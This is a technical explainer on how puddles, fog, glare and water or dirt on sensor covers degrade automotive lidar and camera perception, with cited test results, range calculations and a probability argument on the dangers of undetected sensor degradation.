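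Lidar software often recognises lane markings by their contrast with the road, as *Super LiDAR Intensity for Robotic Perception* (2025) does. A film of water weakens the returns from paint and asphalt by about the same factor, but the asphalt drops below the detection threshold first. The markings then become harder to find because their bright points no longer have darker ones around them.

Localization, which works out the vehicle's position by comparing its surroundings with a map, can lose the same markings. It also uses the road surface to estimate the vehicle's height and pitch. If the lidar sees 28 m of road instead of 60 m, the same height error at the far end causes about twice the error in pitch. A map recorded in rain can also cause errors in dry weather, because any mirrored points left in it look like real structures.

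### What a hole in the road points can mean

A puddle, a drop-off and a patch of very dark asphalt can all leave a hole in the point cloud. The table shows what a vehicle might do under each interpretation of the hole.

| Actual cause | Read as a puddle | Read as a drop | Read as dark asphalt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle | correct: slows down | stops or swerves needlessly | enters the water at full speed |
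| Drop | slows down, then drives in | correct: stops or steers around it | drives in at full speed |
| Dark asphalt | slows down needlessly | stops or swerves needlessly | correct: carries on |

Driving into a drop is the worst outcome, but a needless emergency stop at 30 m/s on a wet road is also dangerous.

The shape of a gap in the lidar data only partly helps to distinguish a puddle from a drop in the road. If the road 30 m ahead drops by 1 m, the beam that just clears the edge reaches the lower ground almost 17 m beyond it. The lidar therefore records a gap followed by points 1 m below the original road level. A puddle with a car behind it also produces a gap and points below road level. *Puddle detection* (2016), a student project at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that looking for gaps may not distinguish a puddle from dark ground such as asphalt.

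### Tests that tell the causes apart

Software can use the mirror rule to test whether a point below the road is a reflection or part of a real drop. It fits a plane to the road close to the car, where the beam is steep and most returns reach the sensor. It then takes each point well below that plane, reflects it to the same distance above, and checks for a real object there. A match suggests that the point is a reflection and that there is probably water where its beam crossed the plane. The floor of a real drop should have no matching surface above the plane.

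This test needs an accurate estimate of the road plane. An error of half a degree shifts the plane by 0.35 m at 40 m and moves the reflected point by twice as much, 0.7 m, which is enough to miss the match. Standing water is also level even when the road slopes, so the road plane may differ from the surface that reflects the beam. Similar methods for glass also assume that the software can locate the reflecting surface and that the reflection is an accurate copy of the object. *GRAR* (2026) reports that both assumptions often fail in real cities.

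Sometimes the real object is outside the lidar's view. A beam that bounces off water 10 m ahead can reach a sign 5 m above the road, about 38 m from the car. The lidar then records a false return 5 m below the road. If the lidar's view ends 2 degrees above the horizontal, it cannot detect the sign directly, so the false return has no matching direct return. A beam that bounces into open sky produces no false return to test.

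Another approach, used by GroundGrid, is to discard a point if the straight line from the sensor to that point passes through the known ground. This needs no matching object, but it does need a reliable ground height where the line crosses the ground. GroundGrid therefore skips the check where it has only interpolated the height, which is likely to include the middle of a large puddle, where the road points are missing.

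FugSeg's filter has the opposite weakness, because it could dismiss a real drop in the road as a reflection. If the lowest point in a place is steeply below the last known ground, with a change in slope of more than 7 degrees, the filter treats it as reflection noise and estimates the true height from the surroundings. If a road drops by 1 m at a point 10 m ahead, the line from the edge to the first visible point on the lower ground slopes down at 10 degrees, which is above that limit.

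*MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) looks for false lidar returns from flat mirrors that an attacker has placed at the roadside. The software finds a possible mirror, selects points whose beams pass through it, and checks over several scans whether those points are unusually dark. In nine real recordings, it removed 96.3% of the false returns, and 98.3% of the points it removed were false. The present version would not find puddles, because it sets the ground aside before searching for mirrors, and its scope excludes weather.

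Tests designed for indoor glass also transfer poorly to wet roads. *Detection and Utilization of Reflections in LiDAR Scans through Plane Optimization* (Li, Zhao and Schwertfeger, 2024) uses two signs of a reflective surface: a peak in intensity where the beam meets it at a right angle, and a difference between the strongest and last returns. The beam never meets a flat road ahead at a right angle, so the first sign is absent. The returns can also differ in fog or smoke, as Li and colleagues point out, and raindrops and tyre spray can have the same effect.

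If there are no mirrored points, the change in intensity as the car approaches can separate water from dark asphalt. A patch of dark asphalt should stay darker than the surrounding road by about the same factor, whereas a smooth film of water lets at most 10% of the road's return reach the sensor at 30 m and at most 44% at 10 m. The Carnegie Mellon project similarly used cameras to track whether patches of ground changed in brightness as the vehicle advanced. Its method found most puddles but also raised false alarms in grass, because the vehicle's estimated position was not accurate enough.

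At motorway speed, this evidence comes too late for the car to avoid the hazard by braking. The example car goes from 30 m to 10 m away in 0.67 seconds, but it needs 90 m to stop when braking at 5 m/s².

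## What water and dirt on the sensor cover do to lidar

Rain lands on the lidar's window, the transparent cover that protects the laser and receiver. Dust, salt, pollen and insects also collect there. A layer less than a millimetre thick can reduce the lidar's range more than 100 m of falling rain in the beam's path.

Every lidar pulse crosses the layer of water or dirt on the sensor cover twice, on its way out and on its way back. The layer also stays in place. A raindrop falling at 7 m/s crosses a beam 1 cm wide in 1.4 ms and is gone by the next scan, but a drop stuck to the cover affects measurements in the same directions scan after scan.

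The beam is also narrowest near the lidar. A drop 3 mm wide covers 9% of a beam 10 mm wide, but all of a beam 2 mm wide. Some lidars steer the laser with mirrors only a few millimetres across, which keeps the beam about as narrow as a raindrop (Pao, Howorth and colleagues, 2024, *Investigation of Automotive LiDAR Vision in Rain from Material and Optical Perspectives*). A wider beam loses a smaller share of its light to each drop, but each drop affects the beam in more directions. On a spinning lidar with a cylindrical cover 4 cm in radius, a 3 mm drop is at least partly in a 10 mm beam for about 19 degrees of each turn.

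An even film on the sensor cover dims the lidar's pulses, which shortens its range. A drop bends them, so points go missing or appear in the wrong place. A dense layer, such as foam, reflects some of the light straight back into the receiver, which can blind the lidar.

### How much range an even film costs

If a film passes a fraction T of the light each way, received power falls by a factor of T². Trierweiler (2022), in *Detektion und Klassifizierung unterschiedlicher Bedeckungen auf Abschlussscheiben von LiDAR-Sensoren*, a German dissertation on dirty lidar covers, derives this factor and what follows from it. In clear air, received power also falls with the square of distance, so the range falls by a factor of T. With T = 0.7, the example car's 150 m becomes 105 m. Including the loss in the air gives:

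R × exp(αR) = T × R₀

| Light the film passes each way | Clear air | Rain, α = 0.002 per metre | Fog, α = 0.03 per metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 150 m | 118 m | 42 m |
| 90% | 135 m | 109 m | 40 m |
| 70% | 105 m | 88 m | 36 m |
| 50% | 75 m | 66 m | 30 m |

With T = 0.7 in rain, the range is 88 m, just under the example car's 90 m stopping distance. The car would therefore detect this target too late to stop, even if it reacted instantly. In fog, the same film shortens the range by only 6 m, because the fog has already removed most of the range.

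A film removes the same share of the light at every distance. With T = 0.7, it removes 51%, as much as rain with an α of 0.002 per metre removes when the target is 178 m away. A film like this could explain the steady loss on the steel sign in the South Korean road test.

A film on the sensor cover can remove most of the points on a distant target while the point cloud close to the car still looks complete. At 50 m, the example target returns nine times the detection threshold power, and a film with T = 0.7 reduces this to just over four times the threshold. At 120 m, with the threshold at five standard deviations of the noise, the same film lowers the chance of detection per pulse from over 99% to about 12%.

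The calculation assumes that the film is equally thick everywhere the light crosses it, that noise and the detection threshold stay the same, and that the target is matt and wider than the beam. T is relative to a clean cover. For a target smaller than the beam in both directions, received power falls with the fourth power of distance, so the range is proportional to the square root of T and drops by 16% in this example. The return from a flat road falls with the cube of distance, which would shorten a 60 m view of dry asphalt to 47 m.

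### Tests with dust, salt and pollen

Trierweiler tested the proportional rule with an Ouster lidar in a laboratory 25 m long. Polycarbonate plates were placed in front of the lidar, some coated with dust, salt or pollen and two damaged with iron grit to imitate stone chips. A panel that reflects 10% of the light moved away from the lidar in half-metre steps, from 2.5 to 22.5 m. Because the lidar's range exceeded the length of the room, a grey filter that passes 63% of the light stayed in the path throughout.

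With a clean plate, the lidar recorded half of the possible points on the panel at a distance of 21 m. The dirtiest pollen plate passed 53% as much light as the clean one, which should have reduced that distance to about 11 m, but the measured distance was 6.3 m.

The results for all the plates lie close to a straight line, but the line reaches zero range when 17.5% of the light still gets through. Trierweiler suggests that dirt may scatter stray light onto the detector and raise the noise, but did not test this. Extending the line to cleaner covers gives a 37% loss of range at T = 0.7 and about 60% at T = 0.5. These two figures are extrapolations, because even the clean plate let through no more than 57% of the light with the filter in place. If they also held for the example car, its range with T = 0.7 would be about 95 m in clear air and 81 m in rain. It would be safer to treat the 105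 m and 88 m from the simple rule as upper limits.

The range also depends on the chosen detection probability. With the clean plate, the range was 21 m if the lidar had to record half of the possible points and 12 m if it had to record 95% of them.

Anyone repeating this test needs to exclude scattered light when measuring T. Trierweiler kept light scattered by the dirt from reaching the power meter, because a change in direction of only 0.2 degrees moves a beam by half a metre at 150 m. Including this light would make the cover seem cleaner than it is for a lidar.

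There is less evidence on how dirty the covers get in normal driving. Trierweiler cites an experiment in which researchers mounted plastic plates behind cars' radiator grilles. The dirtiest plate, from a drive in alternating rain and sunshine, passed 65.4% of the light. Trierweiler assumes that covers often get this dirty, although this was the experiment's worst result. Water can quickly reduce the transmitted light to similar levels. When Trierweiler sprayed a clean plate, small drops reduced it to 75%, and merging drops reduced it to about 51% before the largest ran off.

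### How drops bend the beam

Water absorbs very little light at 905 nm. Trierweiler estimates that a drop with a radius of 3 mm absorbs only 2.4% of the light passing through its centre. A drop disrupts the beam mainly because its curved surface bends the light. A hemispherical drop 3 mm wide acts as a lens with a focal length of about 4.5 mm. Light from a nearly parallel beam focuses just beyond the drop and then spreads by up to about 18 degrees to each side. At 50 m it would cover a patch more than 30 m across, so hardly any of it would reach the target.

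Pao and colleagues simulated a laser beam passing through a polycarbonate cover to a detector. The detector received 91% of the power without water on the cover and 10% with a 1 mm drop in the middle of the beam. If the drop weakened the returning light by the same proportion, the example car's range in that direction would fall from 150 m to about 16 m.

A flat film of water does much less harm, because it shifts the beam sideways by less than the film's thickness and leaves its direction unchanged. Ripples turn the beam. Where the water surface slopes by 1 degree, the beam turns by a third of a degree and lands 0.9 m off at a range of 150 m. If the returning light crosses a different part of the film, the receiver may be pointed away from the spot the beam hit and record nothing. If it crosses the same slope, the lidar can detect a real surface but record it in the wrong direction.

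Drops may also create false returns. Pao and colleagues simulated a cover with many hemispherical drops and found scattered points closer to the lidar than the target. They attribute these points to reflection and refraction in the drops.

### What blinded the lidars in Graz

A research team in Graz, Austria, put dew, dirt, artificial dirt, foam, water and oil on the covers of two lidars. Their dataset, *Contaminations on Lidar Sensor Covers* (2022), contains point clouds from one, a spinning 64-beam Ouster, and the main peaks of the returning signal from the other, a single-beam Riegl. These peaks can show a reflection from the cover as well as one from the target.

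The trade publication DVN reports that the team counted reflections from a target over a fixed time and took five measurements for each contaminant. A clean cover gave 110 points. Dew, foam and artificial dirt over the whole transmitter caused severe faults, including complete blindness in the single-beam lidar. Dew also left the Ouster lidar almost blind.

Dew contains little water, but its tiny drops can cover the whole window without the clear gaps that larger drops leave for the beam. Pao and colleagues, summarising this work and an earlier study of damaged covers, say that larger drops reduced the number of points on the target, whereas dew could blind the lidar completely. A thinner point cloud is harder to recognise as a fault than complete blindness, because a darker or more distant target also returns fewer points.

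Dew, foam and artificial dirt also reflected light from the cover back into the single-beam lidar. The cover is so close that this reflection arrives while the laser is still sending its pulse and can overload the receiver. A receiver that takes 20 nanoseconds to recover cannot detect anything nearer than 3 m. A lidar that keeps only the first return could also report the cover and miss the object behind it, unless it discards points at such short range.

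The number of points on one target does not measure how much each contaminant reduced the lidar's range. DVN notes that the effect of the target's distance and material remained a question for future work.

### Why a water-repellent coating can make things worse

A coating changes the shape of the drops on a cover. Engineers describe the shape by the contact angle, which is the angle between the surface and the edge of a drop, measured through the water. Below 90 degrees the surface is hydrophilic and water tends to spread out. Between 90 and 150 degrees it is hydrophobic and water forms rounded drops. Above 150 degrees it is superhydrophobic and the drops are almost spherical.

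Pao and colleagues placed single drops of 0.5 to 30 microlitres on polycarbonate covers with contact angles of 57, 82, 90 and 152 degrees. A 905 nm lidar pointed up through each cover at a flat target 2.25 m away. The superhydrophobic 152-degree cover preserved more of the lidar's view than the others, followed by the 57- and 82-degree covers. The hydrophobic 90-degree cover did worst, although hydrophobic coatings are commonly sold to keep surfaces clean. Its drops were nearly hemispheres, whose steep sides bend light strongly or trap it.

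With a 30-microlitre drop, the average reflectivity of the points that remained around the main gap fell by 11% on the cover at 57 degrees but by only 5% on the one at 90 degrees, which was the worst cover. A degradation monitor that checked only the reflectivity of recorded points would therefore rate the worst cover as the least affected. The gaps could also be larger in traffic, because some weakened returns that are detectable at the test distance of 2.25 m would be too faint at 100 m.

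Tests with single drops on a level cover do not show how wind and further rain move the water. Li, Pao and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Automotive Sensor Perception in Rain*, tested five covers in a small wind tunnel at 50, 75 and 100 km/h. They compared a pulsed lidar with a continuous-wave lidar that varies the frequency of its beam. For each, they measured the number of points on a target in rain as a share of the number in dry conditions.

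| Cover | Water on the cover | Pulsed lidar | Continuous-wave lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly hydrophilic (17°) | film | keeps more of its points | worst results, with near-total loss in some conditions |
| Contact angle about 70–110° | rounded drops that stick | nearly blind | less affected than by a film |
| Superhydrophobic (152°) | drops that roll or bounce off | keeps more of its points | keeps most of its points |

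For a pulsed lidar, a hydrophobic coating helps only if the drops leave quickly. Large drops slide off under their own weight, but small ones stick until they merge with others or the wind moves them. A coating that works well on a windscreen at speed may therefore leave small drops on the lidar cover of a slow or stationary car, where they act as lenses. On a hydrophilic cover, water forms a thin, steady film that lets most of the light through, but heavier rain can make the film thick and rippled. Pao and colleagues report from earlier tests that hydrophilic covers preserved the lidar's view only at lower rain intensities.

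On a superhydrophobic surface, drops usually bounce off within 20 milliseconds, less time than a typical scan takes. But the coating may be too delicate to survive a wiper and road grit. Pao and colleagues cleaned their other covers with soap and a microfibre cloth, but only rinsed the superhydrophobic one and shook it dry.

Li and colleagues think that a film of water disturbs the phase and frequency of the continuous beam. A still, even film seems unlikely to do this, because it delays the light by a tiny, constant amount. A film that ripples in the wind could. Absorption could also contribute if the lidar operated at 1,550 nm, as many continuous-wave models do. Trierweiler cites work in which water absorbed about a hundred times as much light at 1,550 nm as at 905 nm. On that basis, a film 0.5 mm thick would pass over 99% of the light each way at 905 nm but only about 67% at 1,550 nm.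 Someone choosing a coating therefore needs to know the type of lidar and its wavelength.

The wind-tunnel test is better for comparing covers than for predicting range on the road. The target was inside the tunnel, whose test section is only 1.1 m long, so the light crossed far less rain than it would to reach a car 100 m ahead. Li and colleagues' conclusion that drops on the cover matter more than drops in the air may therefore not hold at long range. The test also cannot separate the effect of speed from that of rain, because doubling the wind speed multiplied the rain rate at the sensor by three to six.

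### When dirt builds up and dries

Dirt usually collects more slowly than rain. In *Failure Mode Investigation to Enable LiDAR Health Monitoring for Automotive Application*, Chang, Jafarzadeh and colleagues describe how a thin layer of dust, snow or salt first scatters the light and shortens the lidar's range. Only a thicker layer blocks part of the view completely, so a monitor that looks for missing parts of the view would find the problem late.

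Dirt is harder to remove once it has dried. *Experimental Analysis of Various Blockage Performance for LiDAR Sensor Cleaning Evaluation* (2023), a South Korean study, tested cleaning on lidar covers soiled with several dusts, artificial bird droppings and crickets. The researchers sprayed 3.5 g of each dust mixture onto a cover, then used a one-second jet of water and one of air. This cleaned at least 94.5% of the area when the mixtures were still wet and contained 10 or 30% dust. Five minutes of drying made little difference to some dusts at 10%, but a clear difference to most at 30%. Drying lowered the cleaned share by 62 percentage points for bird droppings. A mixture containing 50% kaolin, a fine white clay, stayed almost entirely in place even when wet.

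These figures come from photographs of the cover, so they measure how much area remained dirty but not how much range the lidar lost. Two covers with the same dirty area can pass very different amounts of light. The lidar may lose range even behind a clean cover if stones have chipped it, because Trierweiler's plates with imitation stone chips also reduced range.

Results from one car may not apply to another. In *Simulation of LIDAR sensors in real environmental conditions*, Vargas Rivero (2024) argues that a general model of cover dirt is not possible, because the cover's shape and material determine what sticks to it and how. He instead proposes collecting real dirt samples, measuring how they change the light and using the results in a simulation. For a new vehicle, the samples need to come from a cover with the same shape, material and position as its own.

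## What rain, glare and dirt do to cameras

Cameras and lidar receive light through the same air, and often through the same kind of window. Fog, water drops and dirt appear in the camera image as false brightness and lost detail, not as gaps.

### How fog lowers contrast with distance

Fog removes some of an object's light on its way to the camera, and it also scatters daylight from elsewhere into the camera's view. The standard formula adds the two:

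brightness in the image = object × exp(−αR) + fog × (1 − exp(−αR))

Here α is the extinction coefficient, R is the distance, and "fog" is the brightness of fog so thick that nothing shows through it. Subtracting the fog's brightness from both sides gives the contrast between the object and the fog behind it:

contrast at distance R = contrast in clear air × exp(−αR)

Light from an object crosses the fog once to reach a camera, whereas a lidar pulse crosses it twice. Fog aside, the camera's signal also doesn't weaken with the square of distance, because a more distant surface covers fewer pixels but each pixel stays equally bright.

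In fog with a visibility of 100 m, α is about 0.03 per metre. Suppose that pixel values are proportional to brightness and that a dark car seen through clear air would be 200 levels darker than the fog, on an ordinary image's 255-level scale. At 42 m, where the example car's lidar loses its target, the difference is still 57 levels. At 100 m it is 10 levels, and at 150 m it is only 2. Camera noise can hide a difference that small, leaving the car's pixels the same smooth grey as those around them.

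The same formula applies to dust and tyre spray, with the thickness of the cloud as the distance. The 5 m of spray that cut the lidar's range from 150 m to 91 m would leave 61% of the contrast of everything behind it. Falling rain with an α of 0.002 leaves 74% even at 150 m, so rain often degrades a camera's image more when it is on the glass than when it is in the air.

### Drops and dirt on the glass

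A front camera usually sits behind the windscreen, but the surround-view cameras used for parking and close-range sensing are exposed, according to *WoodScape* (2019), a dataset from such cameras. *Let's Get Dirty* (2019) reports that tyres splash mud and water onto them and that wind deposits dust.

A drop on the glass is too close to be in focus, so it appears as a patch with soft edges. If the lens opening is 2 mm wide, light from each direction crosses the window in a beam 2 mm wide. A 3 mm drop on a window 20 mm in front of the opening covers the whole beam over about 3 degrees and at least part of it over about 14 degrees. On the camera with 2,448 pixels across 81 degrees, the patch is about 360 pixels wide, with a fully covered core of about 70 pixels. A car at 150 m is 19 pixels wide and fits inside the core.

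The drop also acts as a tiny wide-angle lens, filling the patch with a blurred view of the sky and road, so the colours look plausible. *Learning from synthetic photorealistic raindrop for single image raindrop removal* (2026) simulates this by tracing rays through 50 to 70 drops per image and blurring the drops with a disc 7 to 20 pixels wide. In the example, moving the drop to a windscreen 200 mm away would give a similar blur of about 14 pixels. Sometimes the camera focuses on the drops instead, which leaves them sharp and blurs the whole road behind them. *Raindrop Clarity* (2024) includes day and night examples of both cases.

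A thin film of dirt blocks some light and scatters other light into the lens as haze. It reduces the contrast of near and far objects by the same proportion, unlike fog, which affects far objects more. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) notes that transparent soiling is hard to detect because the background remains partly visible, whereas thick mud can block the camera completely. Dirt and drops tend to stay in the same place from frame to frame, as they do on a lidar cover.

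The best coating for a camera may work poorly on lidar. *Performance Degradation of Object Detection Neural Networks Under Natural Visual Contamination* (2026) cites wind-tunnel tests in which hydrophobic camera lenses generally did better than hydrophilic ones. In the single-drop lidar tests, the hydrophobic cover did worst.

### Glare and reflections

A pixel can measure light only up to a limit. Any brighter light saturates the pixel, which then stores the same maximum value, so later processing cannot recover the detail. The sun's disc would be only about 13 pixels wide on the camera above, but the lens and any dirt on the glass spread its light much further. A film barely visible under cloud can therefore whiten much of the image when the car turns towards a low sun. *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows this in public driving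 datasets, including a scene in which sunlight erases the road surface.

Lamps can have a similar effect. *PaniCar* (2025) tested how emergency-vehicle lights affect how confidently four detection models recognise the vehicle carrying them. One model did best at 10 m. At shorter distances the lights saturated the image, and at longer distances they hid the car.

Glare can also produce false obstacles in camera data. In a robot test reported in *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026), severe glare raised the rate of false obstacles from 0.9% to 43.2%. The robot completed 28.6% of its runs in severe glare and 100% without glare. Filtering depth readings by validity and range raised the completion rate in glare to 45.5%, while suppressing readings that the software rated as unreliable raised it to 91.4%. The validity and range filter had evidently let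 most of the harmful readings through.

On a wet road, cameras also see mirror images of lamps and vehicles. These reflections add clutter and can distort distance estimates. If a camera 1.4 m above the road sees a car 40 m ahead, the reflection of a bumper 0.6 m high appears 0.6 m below the road surface. If a detection model draws one box around the car and this reflection, the bottom of the box lines up with the road 28 m ahead. Software that estimates distance from that edge would place the car 12 m too close.

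### Why the image often looks usable

A few drops leave most of the image sharp, and automatic exposure hides some of the remaining loss. If a film blocks 30% of the light, the camera can expose for 43% longer to restore the original brightness, but this adds motion blur. Image processing may also stretch the contrast, which makes a faded car easier for a person to see but amplifies the noise by the same factor. If it turns a difference of 10 levels into 50, it also turns 2 levels of noise into 10.

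A small change to an image can come with a large loss in detection. *Occluded nuScenes* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) adds artificial soiling to a public driving dataset and measures the change with structural similarity, an index that equals 1 for identical images. Blurred patches in the shape of real soiling lowered the index by only 0.074 on average, while the heaviest dirt lowered it by 0.88. In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025), the same kind of blurred patches cut a camera-only detection model's score by 41%. The strength of the blur may have differed between the two papers, so the 0.074 and 41% figures cannot be matched exactly.

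The average brightness and contrast of a camera image can even improve as conditions get worse. In *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023) recorded data from a camera, a lidar and a radar simultaneously in a test hall in Ingolstadt, Germany. A white car drove towards the stationary sensors from 20 m away in dry air, in rain of 16 and 98 mm/h, and in fog with a visibility of about 8 m. The researchers repeated the tests in darkness.

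The daytime images in fog were the brightest and had the highest contrast, measured as the spread of pixel values across the whole image. Yet the detection model's confidence in the car fell sharply and approached the dry level only at short range. Sharpness, which depends on differences between neighbouring pixels, was a better guide by day and was lowest in fog. The lidar's average intensity was also highest in fog, because nearby droplets reflected so much light. A monitor that relied on average contrast and average intensity would therefore have given both sensors their highest ratings in the worst weather. Sezgin and colleagues acknowledge that the rise in contrast may be specific to this hall.

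### Measured losses in object detection

Tests of detection models differ greatly in design. Mahin, Das and colleagues (*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather*, 2026) trained five models on clear daytime images and tested them on real images from other conditions. Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal (*A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction*, 2026) filmed a pedestrian with an exposed camera in real rain. *VALISENS* (2025) ran road tests with a broken lens and with a lens partly covered by a leaf. Mirza, Buerkle and colleagues (*Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions*, 2021) added artificial fog to clear images.

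Most of these tests use mean average precision (mAP), which averages the precision score over object classes. Sabry and colleagues instead measured the share of frames in which the model found the pedestrian.

| Test | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mahin and colleagues | Real rain | mAP falls by 19–35% |
| Mahin and colleagues | Real fog | mAP falls by 0–3% |
| Mahin and colleagues | Night | mAP falls by 50–63% |
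| Mirza and colleagues | Artificial fog | mAP falls from 77.5 to 34.2 |
| Sabry and colleagues | Rain on an exposed lens | frames with a detection fall from 100% to 8.3% |
| *VALISENS* | Broken lens | mAP falls from 0.65 to 0.54 |
| *VALISENS* | Leaf on the lens | mAP falls from 0.65 to 0.28 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Artificial blurred patches | mAP falls from 35.6 to 20.9 |

The tiny average loss in real fog is misleading. Mahin and colleagues give cars, buses, trucks and people equal weight, and all five models did at least as well on buses in fog as in clear weather, but the fog images contain only 23 buses. The score for people fell by 9–13%. The result is also weak evidence about thicker fog. By the contrast formula, an object 20 m away keeps 55% of its contrast when visibility is 100 m but only 5% when visibility is 20 m.

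In rain too, average scores hide large differences between types of vehicle. The models' scores fell by 6–15% for cars and by 51–68% for buses. Some of this drop may come from differences between the training and test datasets rather than from the weather. The models also varied in how trustworthy their confidence scores remained in bad weather.

Sabry and colleagues ran a small test, with one camera, a lightweight detection model and 100 seconds in each condition, but it gives an idea of how badly drops on an exposed lens can affect a camera. A jet of air across the lens raised the share of frames with a detection to 41.6%, still less than half the dry result.

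The position of dirt matters as well as its area. *Performance Degradation of Object Detection Neural Networks Under Natural Visual Contamination* simulated ten levels of mud in six traffic scenes and found that mud near the centre of the image had a particularly strong effect on object detection. On a straight road, distant vehicles appear in that part of a forward-facing camera's image. A degradation monitor that reports only the percentage of dirty pixels would not show whether the dirt is there.

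Training on degraded images improved object detection performance by up to 35% in *Automotive DNN-Based Object Detection in the Presence of Lens Obstruction* (Baris, Li and colleagues, 2025). But when obstruction affected more than 80% of pixels and the video was also compressed, performance fell by up to 90% even after retraining.

### Public datasets of soiled images

Several datasets are useful for developing a degradation monitor, but they label different things. *CLP*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, is one of the few with real dirt on a protective window.

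| Dataset | Soiling | What it labels |
|---|---|---|
| *WoodScape* | real dirt and water | clear, transparent, semi-transparent and opaque areas |
| Occluded nuScenes, by Kumar and colleagues | artificial dirt, water, haze and scratches | objects and map features in the original scene |
| *CLP* | real mud, drops and condensation | the type of object or surface at each pixel |
| *Raindrop Clarity* | real drops, day and night | matching images without drops |

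Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, found problems with the labels and the train/test split of WoodScape's 5,000 public soiling images. The images come in sequences of seven or eight nearly identical frames. The original split puts frames from the same sequence in both the training and test sets, so a model can score well by recognising scenes from its training data. They also found 685 images with clearly wrong labels, 519 with ambiguous ones and about 1,375 with inconsistent use of the classes. They published a new split that keeps each sequence together.

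About 61% of the labelled pixels are soiled, far more than a camera would normally have. A monitor tuned on these images could therefore raise too many false alarms on a mostly clean car. The labels also describe what is on the glass, but not how far away the camera could still detect a pedestrian.

### When camera and lidar fail together

A second sensor helps most when its weaknesses differ from the first one's. Mirza and colleagues compared a camera model and a lidar model on the same public dataset, nuScenes, by day, at night and in rain:

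| Condition | Camera mAP | Lidar mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 66.8 | 55.4 |
| Night | 41.7 | 57.9 |
| Rain | 60.2 | 53.1 |

The columns are not directly comparable, because the camera model draws flat boxes in the image and the lidar model places boxes in three dimensions. The camera's score falls by over a third in darkness, while the lidar's rises slightly, possibly because there is less sunlight to add noise. Rain lowers the camera's score by only 10% and the lidar's by only 4%.

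Dense fog disables both lidar and cameras. At the 8 m visibility in the Ingolstadt tests, the range equation gives a detection range of about 8 m for the example car's lidar target, and a camera by definition has only 5% of the contrast left at that distance. The number of lidar points on the ground fell from about 14,000 in dry air to 8,000 in rain and 2,000 in fog, while the camera model's daytime confidence stayed much closer to its dry level in rain than in fog. The radar detected the car in all conditions, but in the heavy rain it also picked up raindrops up to 11 m away.

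In *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*, Zendel, Huemer and colleagues looked for cases where the camera and lidar failed together in about 41,000 daytime images from A2D2, a driving dataset recorded by Audi. Software picked out images with a visible problem, and people then checked the lidar data from the same moment.

| Problem in the camera image | Images | Lidar also strongly degraded |
|---|---|---|
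| Overexposure | 2,691 | 4 (0.1%) |
| Spray, fog or other particles | 639 | 181 (28%) |
| Underexposure | 125 | 14 (11%) |

Many of the particle cases involved spray from cars on wet motorways, where the lidar lost points on both the road and the vehicles. The underexposed images came from dark objects such as black signs, which reflect too little light for either sensor. The overexposure figure may understate the effect of direct sun on lidar, because many of these images show only a bright sky with the sun out of view. Low sun should still affect a lidar much less than a camera, since it mainly adds noise in directions close to the sun. The method also starts from camera problems, so it cannot count cases where only the lidar failed.

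Models that combine camera and lidar data may depend much more on one sensor than the other. In the tests by Kumar and colleagues, blurred patches on the camera images lowered the combined model's mAP only from 68.5 to 65.7, but removing lidar points lowered it to 50.1. A combined model tested by Mirza and colleagues kept working without camera data but detected nothing without lidar data.

Kumar and colleagues degraded one sensor at a time and removed lidar points at random. Real fog first removes points from distant and dark surfaces, and it affects the camera at the same time. A splash from a lorry can also cover a camera and a lidar that share a housing. The small loss from 68.5 to 65.7 therefore applies only while the lidar's window stays clean.

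## Why undetected degradation is more dangerous than a missing signal

When a lidar stops sending data, the software can detect this within a few scans and switch to a fallback, such as slowing down and relying on radar. Degraded data that arrive normally don't trigger that switch. The software keeps using its old error model, its assumptions about how often the sensor misses objects and how far off its measurements are.

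Missing input is still only the safer failure if the vehicle has a fallback that works, and mild degradation may not matter at all.

### What an empty scan is worth

Suppose there is a 1% chance of an obstacle ahead, and a healthy lidar would detect it 99% of the time. If false returns are ignored, Bayes' rule gives the odds of an obstacle after a scan that detects nothing:

odds after an empty scan = odds before × miss rate

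Before the scan, the odds that an object is present are 1 to 99. A healthy lidar misses 1% of objects, so a scan that detects nothing lowers the odds to 1 to 9,900. If dirt has cut the detection rate to 40%, the lidar misses 60% of objects, and the same result lowers the odds only to 1 to 165.

| Situation | Actual risk of an obstacle | Risk the software calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy lidar | about 1 in 9,900 | about 1 in 9,900 |
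| Degraded lidar, detected | 1 in 166 | 1 in 166 |
| Degraded lidar, undetected | 1 in 166 | about 1 in 9,900 |
| No lidar | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

An empty scan from the degraded lidar still provides information, because it lowers the estimated risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 166. The harm comes from treating that scan as if it came from a healthy sensor, which understates the risk by a factor of 60.

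Undetected degradation can change what the car does. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as slowing down needlessly, the car should slow down whenever the risk of a collision is above 1 in 1,000. It would do so if it had no lidar or knew its lidar was degraded, but it would carry on at full speed if the degradation went undetected.

### Why more scans may not help

Repeated scans make the mistake much worse. Three scans take 0.3 seconds at ten scans a second. If the software treats their misses as independent, it multiplies the odds by 0.01 three times and calculates a risk of about 1 in 99 million. But a dirty window can cause the same miss every time, in which case the actual risk stays at 1 in 166, about 600,000 times higher than the software calculated.

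Even a small chance of a dirty window limits how reliably empty scans show that the road is clear. Suppose the window is this dirty 5% of the time. After three empty scans, the risk that the road is not clear is about 1 in 3,300. Further scans hardly lower it, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the window is dirty. Cleaning the window or detecting the dirt would help more than another hundred scans.

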